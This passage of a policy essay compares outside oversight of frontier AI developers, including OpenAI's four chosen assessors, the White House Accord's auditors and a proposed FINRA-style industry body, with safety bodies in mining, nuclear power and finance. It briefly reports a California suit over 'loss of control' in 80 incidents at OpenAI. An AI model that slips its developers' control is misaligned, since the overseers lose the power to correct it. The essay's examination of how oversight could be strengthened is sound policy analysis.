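| Union safety committees in coal mines | Mostly, by joining inspections and carrying out its own | Yes, before and after inspections | Yes, by shutting down part of a mine |
| Prince William Sound council | Yes, at the terminal | Can advise and comment | No |
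| OpenAI's four assessors | No right to the government's test results; OpenAI selects what they see | No | No |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Depends on each company | No | No |

Outside groups have no enforcement power over frontier AI developers under these agreements. An assessor that finds a dangerous flaw can tell the company, and perhaps the public, but it can't delay a release or sue over the flaw. Public authorities can sue, as California did in November over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents at OpenAI. An unredacted assessment might help in such a case, but OpenAI's agreements don't promise the state a copy.

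The assessors have no seat in negotiations, partly because officials and developers have so little law to negotiate over. They could still ask to attend the government's meetings with developers about test results, where officials might otherwise accept a company's explanation too easily.

These assessors also don't answer to a membership that could replace them. OpenAI chose all four, and it can choose others next time. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details, so even an assessor that takes no money has something to lose by being too critical. Using four organizations helps a little, because OpenAI would have trouble explaining why it had dropped the only one that found a serious flaw.

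The quality of the Accord's auditors is uncertain because its terms leave so much open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm that designed its safety controls to assess them, or keep the worst risks out of the assessment. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work. The gaps she describes are real, though her own company sells assessments of this kind and would probably benefit from such requirements.

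### Could AI developers police one another?

Another proposal would have the industry supervise itself through the FINRA-style body that David Sacks attacked in August 2026. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business, and it needs the SEC's approval for most of its rules.

Sacks worried about startups, but INPO's history suggests that such a body might have too little power over its largest members. INPO could rely on the NRC's power to shut down a reactor, and FINRA relies on the SEC. An AI body could rely only on CAISI, which cannot stop a release, and on a White House that has used its powers unpredictably.

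Developers share some of the risk that united the nuclear companies. After the Hugging Face attack, other companies admitted to similar incidents, and a disaster at one developer would probably bring stricter rules for all. But most American electric utilities had local monopolies in the 1980s, so one rarely gained customers when another's reactor shut down. An AI developer can gain customers within days if a rival has to withdraw a model. Its experts would have a reason to exaggerate a rival's flaws, and the rival would have a reason to hide them. Members might also agree to be lenient with one another and strict with newcomers.

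An industry body could avoid some of this by employing its own inspectors and giving public interest groups access to their reports. It could also copy INPO's practice of taking its findings to the managers' superiors, so that the independent directors on the Accord's board committees could see how their company's safeguards compare with those of its competitors. But when INPO wrote to Peach Bottom's owners, the NRC had already shut down the plant, and every month of delay was costing them money.
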